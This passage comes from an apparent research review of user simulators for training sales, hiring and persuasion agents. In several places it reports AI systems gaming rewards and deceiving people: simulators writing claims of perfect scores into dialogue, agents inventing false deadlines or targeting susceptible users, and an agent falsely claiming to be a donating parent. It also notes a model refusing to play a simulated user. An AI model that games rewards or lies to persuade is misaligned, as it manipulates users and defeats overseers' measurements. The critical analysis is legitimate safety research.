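| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92.0 | 54.9 | 40.8 | 69.92 |

UserLM-R1 pursued the customer's goals more actively than DeepSeek-R1, but its interaction score was almost 13 points lower. That score covers how well the simulated customer identifies problems, how efficient the conversation is, and whether the customer hangs up at the right time. The paper doesn't report these separately. If UserLM-R1 scored lower partly because it stays on the line too long, an agent trained against it would have little incentive to stop pressing the customer.

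The human raters were also divided between UserLM-R1 and DeepSeek-R1. UserLM-R1 won 44 of the 120 comparisons, tied 28 and lost 48. It beat Gemini by 86 wins to 12 losses. The paper says the raters consistently preferred UserLM-R1 to both models, which is true of replies to traps but not of whole conversations.

The raters also compared UserLM-R1-32B with a version trained without reinforcement learning. The final version won 55 conversations and lost 33. On the traps it won 67 and lost 42, but 111 were ties, so the raters saw no difference between the two versions in half of the cases.

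### Whether the simulator learned more than the test

The strategy rubric used to train the simulator rewards the same behaviour as the test's strategy score, and the other three training rubrics also closely match measures in the test. A high score could therefore be partly due to a style of reply that suits this kind of grading.

That can't explain most of the small model's improvement, since reinforcement learning added only 3.1 points to its strategy score. The paper gives no such breakdown for the 32-billion-parameter model, so its gain is harder to judge. The human ratings are evidence against a purely cosmetic gain, but they come from the same 220 conversations and can't show how the simulator would react to a twelfth tactic.

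Sarangi and Salam (2025) give a reason to check this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want, which a simulated customer needs to work out what a seller wants. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe. In one set, characters walk in and out of rooms and move objects, and the model must track who knows where each object is.

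| Question set | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM, not used in training | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |

The first three rows give the result of training on that set alone, and the last gives the range over seven combinations of training sets. The model became very good at the kinds of questions it practised but did not improve on unfamiliar ones. The gain disappeared even when only the question format changed. After training on yes-or-no questions about the FANToM conversations, the model scored 40.9% overall on two tasks that asked for lists of characters from the same conversations, slightly below its 43.0% before training.

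Hi-ToM also produced a strange result. Its simplest questions are about what one person thinks, and its hardest are about what A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks. The untrained model answered 65.8% of the simplest questions and 34.2% of the hardest correctly. After training on the three easier levels but not the hardest, it answered 73.3% of the simplest and 94.2% of the hardest correctly. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned a pattern in the templates used to generate the stories.

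Sarangi and Salam tested one small model on comprehension questions. UserLM-R1's best version is more than four times larger and learned from example conversations before reinforcement learning. The evidence on theory of mind is also mixed, since they cite an earlier study by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning did raise scores. A simulator may not need a general theory of mind, as long as it responds sensibly to whatever the agent tries. But an agent in training can try tactics beyond the eleven used to train UserLM-R1. A fairer test would leave three or four of the eleven out of UserLM-R1's training and measure how it handles them.

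### What makes a simulator resist repetition

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the crudest shortcuts, repeating a claim without arguing for it. Its simulated people rate their agreement with statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 1, and a persuader has four messages to change that rating. In one condition the persuader is GPT-5, and in the other it is a program that only repeats that the statement is true, or that it is false.

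The comparison covers three simulators. The first is a language model with ordinary instructions to play a person. The second adds a map of related beliefs to those instructions, such as the belief that short videos reduce attention. The third uses the map as a *Bayesian network*, in which changing the probability of one belief changes the probabilities of others. A language model splits each message into claims and rates their relevance and direction. A program then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that matches them.

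Repetition moved the first simulator's opinion 0.076 further than GPT-5's arguments did and the second simulator's 0.098 further, but it moved the Bayesian network's 0.069 less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the first simulator's opinion shifted by 0.003 in response to GPT-5 and by 0.893 in response to repetition. Moore and colleagues ranked the repeating program against five current language models. It came second on the first simulator, first on the second simulator and last on the Bayesian network. Training an agent against either of the first two simulators would therefore reward it for repeating itself.

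Putting the belief map in the instructions did not help, but calculating the changes outside the language model did. UserLM-R1 falls between these designs because it carries explicit values from turn to turn but uses the language model to set how much they change.

The network's realism is less certain than its resistance to manipulation. A judge model scored it 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulator. But the network was hardly better than the ordinary simulator at predicting how particular people's beliefs would change, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. Moore and colleagues also didn't test the repeating program on people, so we don't know how much a simulator's beliefs should change in response to it.

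Reasoning before replying can even make a simulator less faithful to its instructions. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had six models play customers in three sets of service tasks. A judge model checked whether each customer kept to its facts, goals, rules and the expected format. Prompting the models to reason before replying lowered the combined score in 14 of the 18 pairings of model and task set. The score also fell in 14 pairings when the models rewrote their progress as text before every reply, as in the first stage of Mehri and colleagues' method.

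ARGUS itself raised the score in 15 of the 18. It keeps the customer's goals in a stack, as the agenda-based simulators of 2007 did. The language model can change the stack only through a few fixed operations, such as adding or removing a goal. No one in these tasks tries to manipulate the customer, and Zheng and colleagues were testing their own design with their own score. Still, their results, like those of the persuasion experiment, favour a state that the language model can't freely rewrite.

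### A customer who resists too much

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 participants discussed decisions with an AI agent. In financial decisions, participants shifted towards harmful options at a rate of 62.3% when the agent was secretly steering them and 35.8% when it was neutral. Giving the manipulative agent established psychological tactics made no clear difference, with a rate of 59.6%. A simulated customer who always resists would therefore be unrealistic, and one who only recognises tactics from a list might miss an agent that manipulates people without them.

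Chen's conversations from the matchmaking service suggest how much resistance is normal. When the sales agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real customers' next messages expressed resistance and 41.4% showed the customer considering the offer. Simulated customers resisted too rarely, in 10.7% of cases, but a customer who resisted every push would be much further from the real rate. Not every push is deceptive, and people should resist false claims more often than honest ones.

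The test by Zhang and colleagues can't measure that difference because all 220 conversations contain a trap, so suspicion is always the right response. To measure it, each conversation would need an honest version, in which the discount really does end at midnight or the adhesive is necessary. A good simulator would accept more of the honest offers than the deceptive ones, at rates close to those of people.

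The strategy score also favours customers who argue. In Chen's data, real customers who weren't interested often wrote only "Busy" or "No need". Such a reply resists the seller well, but it contains no counter-question and exposes no contradiction. A customer who argues gives the agent another chance to persuade them.

Too much resistance can also distort training. For example, the seller whose product costs 60 could also offer a discount price of 65. The acceptance rates are again hypothetical.

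| Offer | Profit per sale | Suspicious simulator accepts | People accept | Average reward in simulation | Average reward with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price of 80 | 20 | 20% | 60% | 4 | 12 |
| Pressure at 95 | 35 | 5% | 20% | 1.75 | 7 |
| Discount to 65 | 5 | 90% | 95% | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Training with this simulator would remove the pressure, but it would also teach the seller to give discounts that most buyers don't need. The company would earn 4.75 per conversation instead of 12. Learning would also be slower, because a group in which every reward is the same gives GRPO no learning signal. With eight conversations per group, a seller that always asked for 80 would be refused in all eight in about one group in six.

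*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people on an online forum where posters confirm whether a reply changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so developers can't correct both errors by making the simulator more or less trusting overall. A realistic simulator might need to be harder to impress with an invented expert and easier to upset with a sudden cold tone. The wording of the task also matters, since every model became more resistant when it judged the exchange as an observer instead of playing the person.

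### The retail and hiring agents

Zhang and colleagues also used their simulator, UserLM-R1, to train two commercial agents, one for sales negotiation and one for screening job candidates. For comparison, they trained the same agents with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated user. They divided the agents' intended real users into three groups by how much they know about the subject and how demanding they are. They report that the agents trained with UserLM-R1 did consistently better, especially with assertive buyers on a tight budget and with cautious, exacting experts in hiring.

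The evidence for this is thin. The results appear in a chart, and the text gives no figures, no number of conversations and no definition of performance. It is also unclear whether people from the three groups took part or only simulated versions of them. DeepSeek-R1 is at least a demanding comparison, since it matched UserLM-R1 over whole conversations.

The paper also does not count false deadlines, hidden fees or other manipulative messages from the trained agents. Better results with assertive buyers could mean that the sales agent learned to answer objections honestly or to invent better answers. When Wei and colleagues made their simulated juror more sceptical, the prosecutor agent gave false information in nearly every case. A simulated customer who asks for proof rewards an agent for supplying it, but the simulator usually can't distinguish real proof from false proof.

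Supporting the claim about shortcuts would require comparing how the two sales agents behave. The researchers could run both with the same customers, preferably people, check every statement against the facts given to the agents, and count falsehoods and repeated pushes alongside sales. They could also keep training an agent against UserLM-R1 for much longer and read the conversations whenever the reward jumped. This would test the simulator against an agent that keeps adjusting its messages until something works, whereas the 220 test conversations contain fixed messages.

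Phan and colleagues, whose simulator also reasons before it replies, provide clearer figures on training agents. They trained one agent with their simulator and another with GPT-5.5, using the same method, and tested both in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The first agent averaged 29.5 and the second 26.1. The first scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, so its advantage doesn't depend on one simulator's quirks. But these scores measure task performance and don't show how honestly an agent achieved it. The simulator's reasoning may also not be the cause of the advantage, because Phan and colleagues had trained the simulator on human conversations as well.

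## Simulators trained on human conversations and reported thoughts

UserLM-R1 learned its reasoning from conversations that a language model wrote, including the customer's private thoughts. Phan and colleagues, at Meta and two universities, instead trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on messages that people wrote and, for a smaller set of conversations, on what those people said they were thinking.

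A transcript shows how people word their messages but not why they send them. "OK, thanks" could come from a satisfied customer or one who has given up. A simulator that learns only the wording can write a convincing "OK, thanks" and still react wrongly to what the agent does next.

### What people said they were thinking

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online and had each chat with one of 20 language models, without telling them which. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. While chatting, they attached notes to the messages, which the assistant never saw. Each note gave either their reason for sending a message or their reaction to something the assistant had written. This produced 2,155 conversations with 10,174 notes.

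In one conversation, a person asked for help preparing for a trip and said they were anxious because they had little experience travelling abroad. The assistant sent a standard checklist. The person privately found it generic because it ignored the conference they were travelling to, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. From the transcript alone, the person appears satisfied and just wants a tidier list.

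Jin and colleagues found that leading language models had difficulty inferring the notes from the conversation. Giving a model the notes produced a 41.7% relative improvement in its predictions of what users would do. The notes therefore contain information that the transcript lacks, though they may not accurately explain why people acted. People tidy up their reasons when they write them down, and stopping to write may change what they do next. The assistants also weren't selling anything, so the notes contain little about how people think when a salesperson pressures them.

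### Three stages of training

Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS from two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

1. **Messages.** The model learns to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations and other records of behaviour.
2. **Thoughts.** On the ThoughtTrace conversations, it learns to write the person's reasons and reactions as private reasoning, followed by the message the person sent.
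3. **Reinforcement learning.** It practises 23 existing tasks in imitating people and a new one in behaving like a difficult customer.

The second stage repaired damage done by the first, and took 45 minutes compared with almost five days. After learning from messages without reasoning attached, the model largely stopped reasoning. Phan and colleagues measured the effect with a test that requires the model to reproduce students' math mistakes.

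| Version of the larger model | Score | Median words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 60.7 | 540 |
| After training on messages | 25.7 | 56 |
| After reinforcement learning, without the thoughts stage | 36.0 | 1 |
| Complete MIMESIS | 63.0 | 583 |

On this test, the reported thoughts mostly restored an ability that the original model already had. Invented thoughts might have restored it too, but Phan and colleagues did not train a version on them, so their results don't show how much it matters that the thoughts came from people.

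For the third stage, they had GPT-5.6 search the ThoughtTrace conversations for ways users made the assistant's work harder, and group these into 13 behaviours. The most common, with 285 cases, was judging an answer by a preference the user had never stated. In 94 cases the user added demands after the assistant had made progress, and in 78 the user didn't properly answer a clarifying question. Users also, among other things, contradicted themselves, insisted on something impossible, or left out a detail and then blamed the assistant for not guessing it.

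The simulator then plays a customer in a support conversation. It has to show one of these behaviours or, in a third of the conversations, none. A judge model scores whether the behaviour appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable moment (p), whether the conversation sounds natural (n) and whether the customer keeps to the facts and the task (c):

reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. At the start of training, the larger model did this in 41% of conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but it had almost stopped after 50 updates. Consistency has the smallest weight, so a simulated customer that acts its part perfectly but ignores the facts can still get a reward of 0.9.

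Adding this task raised the larger model's similarity to people on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2, on the index where people scored 91.8. The model scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation when it had no difficult behaviour to show, so the training had not made it uncooperative in general. On another benchmark, however, a judge model could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

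All 13 behaviours are things users do to an assistant, and none describes how a user responds when the agent applies pressure or makes a false claim. MIMESIS therefore gives agents practice with vague, changing and unreasonable requests, but training on these behaviours doesn't teach MIMESIS to resist a dishonest seller.

### From private thoughts to coaching notes

After training the simulator, Phan and colleagues froze its weights and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an agent. The agent practised in five of the environments that Qian and colleagues had built, including ones for travel planning and persuasion.

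The coaching notes, which another model writes from the simulator's private thoughts and replies, take effect through the agent's original messages. Given the conversation so far, H, the software calculates how likely each token of a message would have been with its note, h, and without it:

Δ = log π(token | H, h) − log π(token | H)

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−5Δ))

Suppose a token had a probability of 20% without the note. If the note raises this to 30%, the token's weight is 0.88. If the note lowers it to 10%, the weight is 0.03, and if the note makes no difference, the weight is 0.5. Training makes each token more likely according to its weight, in addition to the usual GRPO update. Coaching therefore does very little to make a poor choice of words more likely, but it doesn't directly make it less likely. The thoughts and notes are used only during training, and the finished agent receives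 only the conversation.

In one example, the agent was supposed to argue against making companies disclose climate information, but its messages supported the user's existing view that disclosure should be mandatory. The simulator generated thoughts that the agent was repeating itself. An illustrative note advises the agent to acknowledge that transparency is valuable, then ask whether it requires a law, given the costs of compliance and the alternatives.

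This is fair advice for a persuader, but the coach could also use its access to private thoughts less fairly. If a simulated customer's thoughts reveal a fear of missing out, a coach trying to increase sales could recommend mentioning a deadline. The agent would never see a real customer's thoughts, but it could learn how anxious people write and which remarks work on them. The agent trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out susceptible users from much weaker clues.

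Phan and colleagues also prove a condition under which the notes help. If the words with larger weights tend to lead to higher reward at every point the agent reaches, then an agent that followed the weights exactly would get at least as much reward as before. Thoughts that misrepresent the user could break this condition. Because the condition concerns reward, notes that teach a deception that increases reward would satisfy it.

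### Results with unfamiliar users

The table compares how the agents scored with the nine unfamiliar simulated users. It also includes the untrained agent and InfoPO, another training method that credits each turn for how much the user's answer changes what the agent does next. Three of the eight test environments were also new to the agents.

| How the agent was trained | Average score | Average rank |
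|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 18.49 | 4.47 |
| GRPO with GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 | 3.42 |
| InfoPO with MIMESIS | 26.65 | 3.20 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS | 29.54 | 2.15 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 1.75 |

Phan and colleagues describe the scores as means across the environments, but simple means of the separate results they list differ from those scores. The ranks, which don't depend on how the environments are weighted, put the five agents in the same order as the scores.

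Two of the nine test users, Osim-8B and Ditto-8B, come from earlier projects that share data or training tasks with MIMESIS. This overlap apparently didn't favour the agent trained with MIMESIS, whose average lead over the agent trained with GPT-5.5 was 3.4 points with both the four purpose-built simulators and the five general models. The training method mattered about as much as the simulator, since the InfoPO agent was also trained with MIMESIS but scored only slightly higher than the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

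The result in the persuasion task, the environment closest to selling, is less favourable than the averages. The table shows eight of the nine users. It omits Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user, so every agent scored zero with it.

| Simulated user | Not trained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
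| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |

Training with GPT-5.5 made the agent less persuasive than the untrained model with all eight simulated users, although persuasion was one of the tasks it had practised. The coached agent became more persuasive with five users and less persuasive with three, and its score with Claude Sonnet 5 fell by almost half. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, but the differences are large. The coached agent seems to have learned ways of arguing that work on some language models but not others, and nobody knows which of these models respond to arguments as real people do.

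Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any of these agents with people, that their scores don't measure effects on users' trust, autonomy or welfare, and that task rewards can favour manipulation. Suh and colleagues' study of writing assistants is still the best evidence that a simulator trained on human conversations produces an agent people prefer, but their simulator didn't use reported thoughts.

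### Asking whether a reply could be real

Training a model to predict recorded messages treats the exact words a person used as the only right answer, though the same person could have said many other things. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* replaces this with a test of plausibility. A judge model sees some of a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one from the user and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1, if the first is clearly the real one, to 7, if the simulated reply seems more likely to be real. The reward is

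r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A simulated reply that the judge can't tell from the real one scores 4 and earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this limit because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones.

They then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's reply from pairs like these. The table shows how often people chose the simulated reply by mistake.

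| Simulator's training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarded for matching what the user said | 50% | 52% |
| Rewarded for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

In chatbot conversations, participants found the simulated replies more human than the humans' own replies. On Reddit, the new reward did no better than rewarding similarity. The participants judged single replies, and a reply can sound human while misrepresenting what the person would have decided. For example, "Fine, I'll take it" sounds natural, but a seller needs to know whether this particular customer would have said it.

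A model that evaluates a conversation from the beginning can detect habits that no single reply reveals. In *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, called a discriminator, for Ash, a mental health chatbot. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate users in up to 160,000 real sessions. The discriminator then learned to tell real sessions from simulated ones, updating its estimate after every user message. The simulator received a positive reward for each message that made the session look more real and a negative reward for each that made it look more simulated.

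Zhu and colleagues expected that continuously optimizing the simulator for this reward would produce patterns that fooled the discriminator without being realistic. They instead generated eight alternatives at the most revealing points, paired the best with the worst, and trained the simulator to prefer the better one. They then trained a new discriminator on the improved simulator's conversations. After three rounds, the discriminator did little better than chance. Across versions of the chatbot, error rates with simulated users also correlated strongly with error rates with real users. This suggests the simulator is useful for testing chatbots, but Zhu and colleagues have not yet used it to train one.

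### Written criticism

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the judge write a critique as well as give a score, because a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether the simulator was too polite or too predictable. The simulator then makes a second attempt, given the critique, and GRPO compares the first and second attempts in one group. If the second attempts score higher, training makes similar replies more likely even without a critique.

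They tested this on ten tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after ordinary GRPO and 0.726 with critiques. The critiques helped on eight tasks, but scores fell slightly on the other two, which were playing characters from novels and reproducing students' mistakes.

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets in a task where two characters negotiate or socialise while hiding private information. Training with critiques preserved this ability better. A critique can identify a leaked secret even when the total score rises. However, because the judge is a language model, the simulator learns that model's representation of human behaviour and may pick up its misconceptions.

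### Simulators that game their own rewards

A simulator trained with reinforcement learning can, like the task agent, raise its reward by exploiting whatever produces the score. *OdysSim*, the project that assembled the 62 collections used for MIMESIS, documents two ways this happened.

The first involved the same task with two characters. A judge rated qualities such as their relationship, and the simulator learned to put claims about the rating into the dialogue, such as that the relationship deserved a perfect score. The project's detector and penalty almost eliminated these replies, at least by the detector's own count.

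The second came from a judge that subtracted points for every mistake. Replies that said little gave it little to criticise, so the simulator's answers shrank to phrases such as "I'm fine". The researchers switched to scoring against written criteria and added rewards for matching the length and vocabulary of the real replies. The answers then returned to more realistic lengths.

A simulated customer who says "I'm fine" whatever happens gives the agent no reason to ask good questions, and an agent trained with it could learn to stop asking. Developers could easily mistake such short replies for realism, because real customers often write only a few words. They might even welcome the replies as a correction to the long, polite messages of a role-playing simulator.

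### Replies to yesterday's agents

Even a simulator that perfectly imitates recorded users has to extrapolate when an agent does something no recorded agent did. For example, training can produce an agent that repeats a false deadline four times. If no recorded agent did this, the data don't show how people respond to it.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that makes this worse. Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated one. They have a language model read each recorded conversation to the end and label it, for example "the user ends up frustrated", then train the simulator to write the user's messages given the label. But the label partly reflects the behaviour of the agent in the recording, whose unhelpful answers may have caused the frustration. Given that label, the simulated user gets frustrated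 even when a new agent answers perfectly.

Their example is a shop assistant that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labeled "bought". A new agent always recommends the better item, and 80% of real customers would buy it. In simulation, half the customers are labeled "bought" and half aren't, and they behave accordingly, so the new agent's success rate is still 50%.

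This would be worse for training than an inaccurate score. If all eight rollouts of a task used the label "bought", the customer would buy in all eight, and GRPO would have no difference in outcome to learn from.

The error also grows with the length of the conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues compare the probability of a simulated user's messages with the probability that real users would write them to the new agent. If the mismatch at each turn has a variance of at least η, the variance of the ratio between the two probabilities after T turns is at least

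(1 + η)ᵀ − 1

When η is 0.1, this is 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. Making the simulator write better doesn't help, because the mismatch comes from the labels.

They propose three remedies: giving the simulator only facts settled before the conversation, such as a customer's low patience; having it update the user's state at every turn from the conversation so far; or giving it a description of the agent it is talking to. They tested the second and third on conversations about buying shoes. They trained simulators on conversations with nine shop assistants with different styles and tested them with four others. The table shows messages to an extremely terse assistant. Its last column shows how much the total length of users' messages varied in long conversations with all four test assistants, relative to people.

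| Simulated user | Words per message | Negative sentiment | Variance relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Fixed label | 25.4 | 26.8% | 7.19 |
| Fixed label, reads the agent's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 2.14 |
| State updated every turn | 14.1 | 18.2% | 1.44 |
| Updated state, reads the agent's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 1.07 |

Updating the state every turn, as UserLM-R1 also does, therefore lets the simulated user react to what the new agent does, in addition to any resistance to manipulation it provides. On WildChat, it shortened conversations from 7.4 turns to 4.8, close to the 4.3 of real users. But it only slightly increased how often simulated users refined their requests step by step, from 28.7% of cases with a fixed label to 30.2% with an updated state, compared with 48.4% for real users.

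The ThoughtTrace notes largely avoid the problem with labels, because people attached them to single messages during the conversation. The larger collection behind MIMESIS avoids it less well. When a recording had no description of the speaker, *OdysSim* used a model to write one from the first 60% of the conversation, so that the description couldn't reveal how the conversation ended. The description can still reflect how the user reacted to the assistant in that part.

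Reading the agent's instructions would help the simulator less in reinforcement learning than in these tests. Training changes the agent's weights but usually not its instructions, so the simulator would see the same text before and after the agent had learned to pressure customers. Developers could instead give the simulator a fresh summary of the agent's recent behaviour, which Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest for commercial agents whose instructions are hidden. Their four unfamiliar shop assistants differed from the others in style, and none had been trained against the simulator. The results show that the simulated customers can adapt to a terse or long-winded assistant, which is easier than coping with one whose training has reinforced whatever phrases work on them.

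## Varying how simulated users behave

An agent trained with one simulated user only needs to find that user's faults to get a high reward. If developers train it with users who behave differently from each other, a phrase that works on some of them fails on others and gets a lower average reward.

The seller in the earlier examples makes a profit of 20 on a fair sale at 80 and 35 on a sale at 95 made under pressure. The weak simulator accepts fair offers 80% of the time and gives in to pressure 90% of the time. Suppose the developers mix in simulated users who accept fair offers 60% of the time and never give in to pressure.

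| Share of users who reject pressure | Average reward for fair offers | Average reward for pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 31.5 |
| 25% | 15 | 23.6 |
| 50% | 14 | 15.8 |
| 75% | 13 | 7.9 |

Fair offers earn more than pressure only when over 56% of the simulated users reject pressure. If the weak users accepted pressure 60% of the time instead of 90%, it would be enough for 29% of users to reject it. Adding a few resistant users therefore won't correct a simulator whose other users almost always give in.

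The calculation assumes that the seller treats everyone alike. In the last row, a seller that could recognise the weak users and pressure only them, while making fair offers to the rest, would earn 16.9, more than with either strategy alone. Varying the simulated users can therefore teach an agent to target the weak ones, as the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did.

### Several simulators at once

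Researchers tried training agents with varied simulated users before chatbots became common. Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) noted in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that varied simulated users prepare an agent for rare requests, but that those users' errors can spread into the agent's policy.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, trained agents to help people find a restaurant, using four simulators separately and together. People then held 50 conversations with each agent.

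| Simulator used in training | Success with training simulators | Success with three unfamiliar simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules, template replies | 97.5% | 80.7% | 76% |
| Handwritten rules, retrieved replies | 90.0% | 92.3% | 84% |
| Small neural network | 99.0% | 72.3% | 34% |
| GPT-based model | 82.0% | 81.8% | 58% |
| All four, equally often | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92% |
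| All four, harder ones more often | 91.6% | 94.7% | 92% |

The agent with the highest score in its own training environment did worst with people. The jointly trained agents led the best single-simulator agent by only four conversations out of 50, which could be chance. But developers who train with all four simulators don't have to guess which one is good.

The method in the last row gives more training time to the simulators with which the agent does badly. Apart from a correction for how often each simulator has already had a turn, its weight is

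weight = 1 / (s − τm)

where s is the agent's success rate with that simulator, m is its lowest success rate with any simulator, and τ is a constant. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with one simulator and 60% with another, and τ is 0.5, the weights are 1.67 and 3.33, so the harder simulator gets two thirds of the conversations. The agent learned faster this way but did no better with people.

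*Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used varied simulators for bargaining and for asking people to donate to charity, tasks where the user and the agent want different things, unlike in restaurant search. Each of its 40 simulated users had a personality, a way of making decisions, and ways to resist persuasion, such as questioning the source or pleading hardship. Training with these users instead of one fixed simulator raised the share of bargaining sessions that ended in a deal from 57.7% to 68.9%, and the success rate in the charity task from 44.0% to 55.3%. The test users were built in the same way as the training users, which favours the varied training. An older agent that practised with a single simulator began getting worse at bargaining after about 600 training conversations, much like the agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with a low-temperature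 customer.

Training with varied simulated users did not make the agent honest. In a sample conversation, the simulated user declines to donate because they have their own children to support. The agent replies that it is a parent too and has given $100. Both claims are false, since the agent is a language model, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues present the reply as a good example of adapting to an anxious personality. If the reward doesn't penalise lies, training with varied users can teach an agent to tailor its lies to each person.

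### Difficult customers

Some simulated users are difficult without opposing the agent's goal. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated customers one of four habits: asking for services the agent can't provide, wandering off the subject, losing patience, or sending messages that are too short or cut off. A separate model tracks which facts the customer has given, so that the agent still eventually gets every fact it needs.

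Off-topic chat lowered success rates the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers. The effect depended heavily on the agent. On booking tasks, off-topic chat reduced GPT-4.1-mini's success rate only from 92.7% to 89.3%, but reduced that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.3% to 27.2%. Impatient customers made all the agents apologise much more, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task.

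Shim and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate successful conversations. When trained with cooperative customers only, it succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative customers but 61.2% with those who asked for unavailable services. When the training included all four habits in equal amounts, it succeeded 93.5% of the time with the first group and 85.7% with the second, and its average over the five kinds of customer rose from 78.8% to 86.9%. However, the same simulator produced the training and test customers, and imitation doesn't lead a model to find the simulator's faults the way reinforcement learning does.

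### Users who have to be won over

A simulated user that answers every question rewards an agent for asking as many as possible. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, the simulated user instead reveals personal matters only after the agent has earned its trust. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) set out the disclosure rules in full and tested them in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*.

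The user has a list of things it might say, divided into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Trust has five levels, from 0 to 4. The user shares only surface facts at levels 0 and 1, may also share feelings at levels 2 and 3, and may share anything at level 4. The main rules are:

| What the agent does | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Reflects the user's feelings accurately | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
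| Keeps doing so in the next exchange | Rises to 3 if it was 2 |
| Responds well when the user shares a feeling | Rises to 4 if it was 3 |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Judges or lectures the user | Falls by one, and the user becomes guarded |

A program applied these rules while generating training conversations, and the simulator learned to follow the rules without it. In English, the share of simulated users who revealed feelings was 68 percentage points higher with a considerate agent than with one that did what the user disliked. For an older, untrained model, the difference was 14 points.

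The rules describe real people less well. In 999 real conversations, people shared deep matters more often after the agent had earned the required level. But when the two sides of the conversation were rated separately, how far the agent advanced did not reliably predict how much the person eventually revealed.

Liu, He and colleagues built the simulator for testing and did not train an agent with it. A simulated customer in a sales task could similarly withhold its budget until the seller had answered its main question, so an agent could no longer get the budget just by asking. Fixed rules also have loopholes. If the agent lectures a user at level 4, the user drops to level 3 and is still willing to share feelings, but a bland reply drops the user to level 1. An agent rewarded for user disclosure could learn to lecture rather than write "I see", or to repeat whatever sympathetic phrase raises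 the level.

### Users whose words get lost

In October 2026, *Not Every User Says It All*, by Bao and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, reported strong evidence that one kind of difficulty doesn't make simulated users better training partners, although the results above suggest that harder users are better. They left a cooperative simulated customer unchanged but hid parts of its replies from the agent. After the opening message, each sentence had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible" in brackets. The agent might see that a customer wants a refund but not see the order number. The customer isn't told that anything is missing, and its knowledge and goals stay the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of lost information.

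Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on the shop tasks from τ²-Bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

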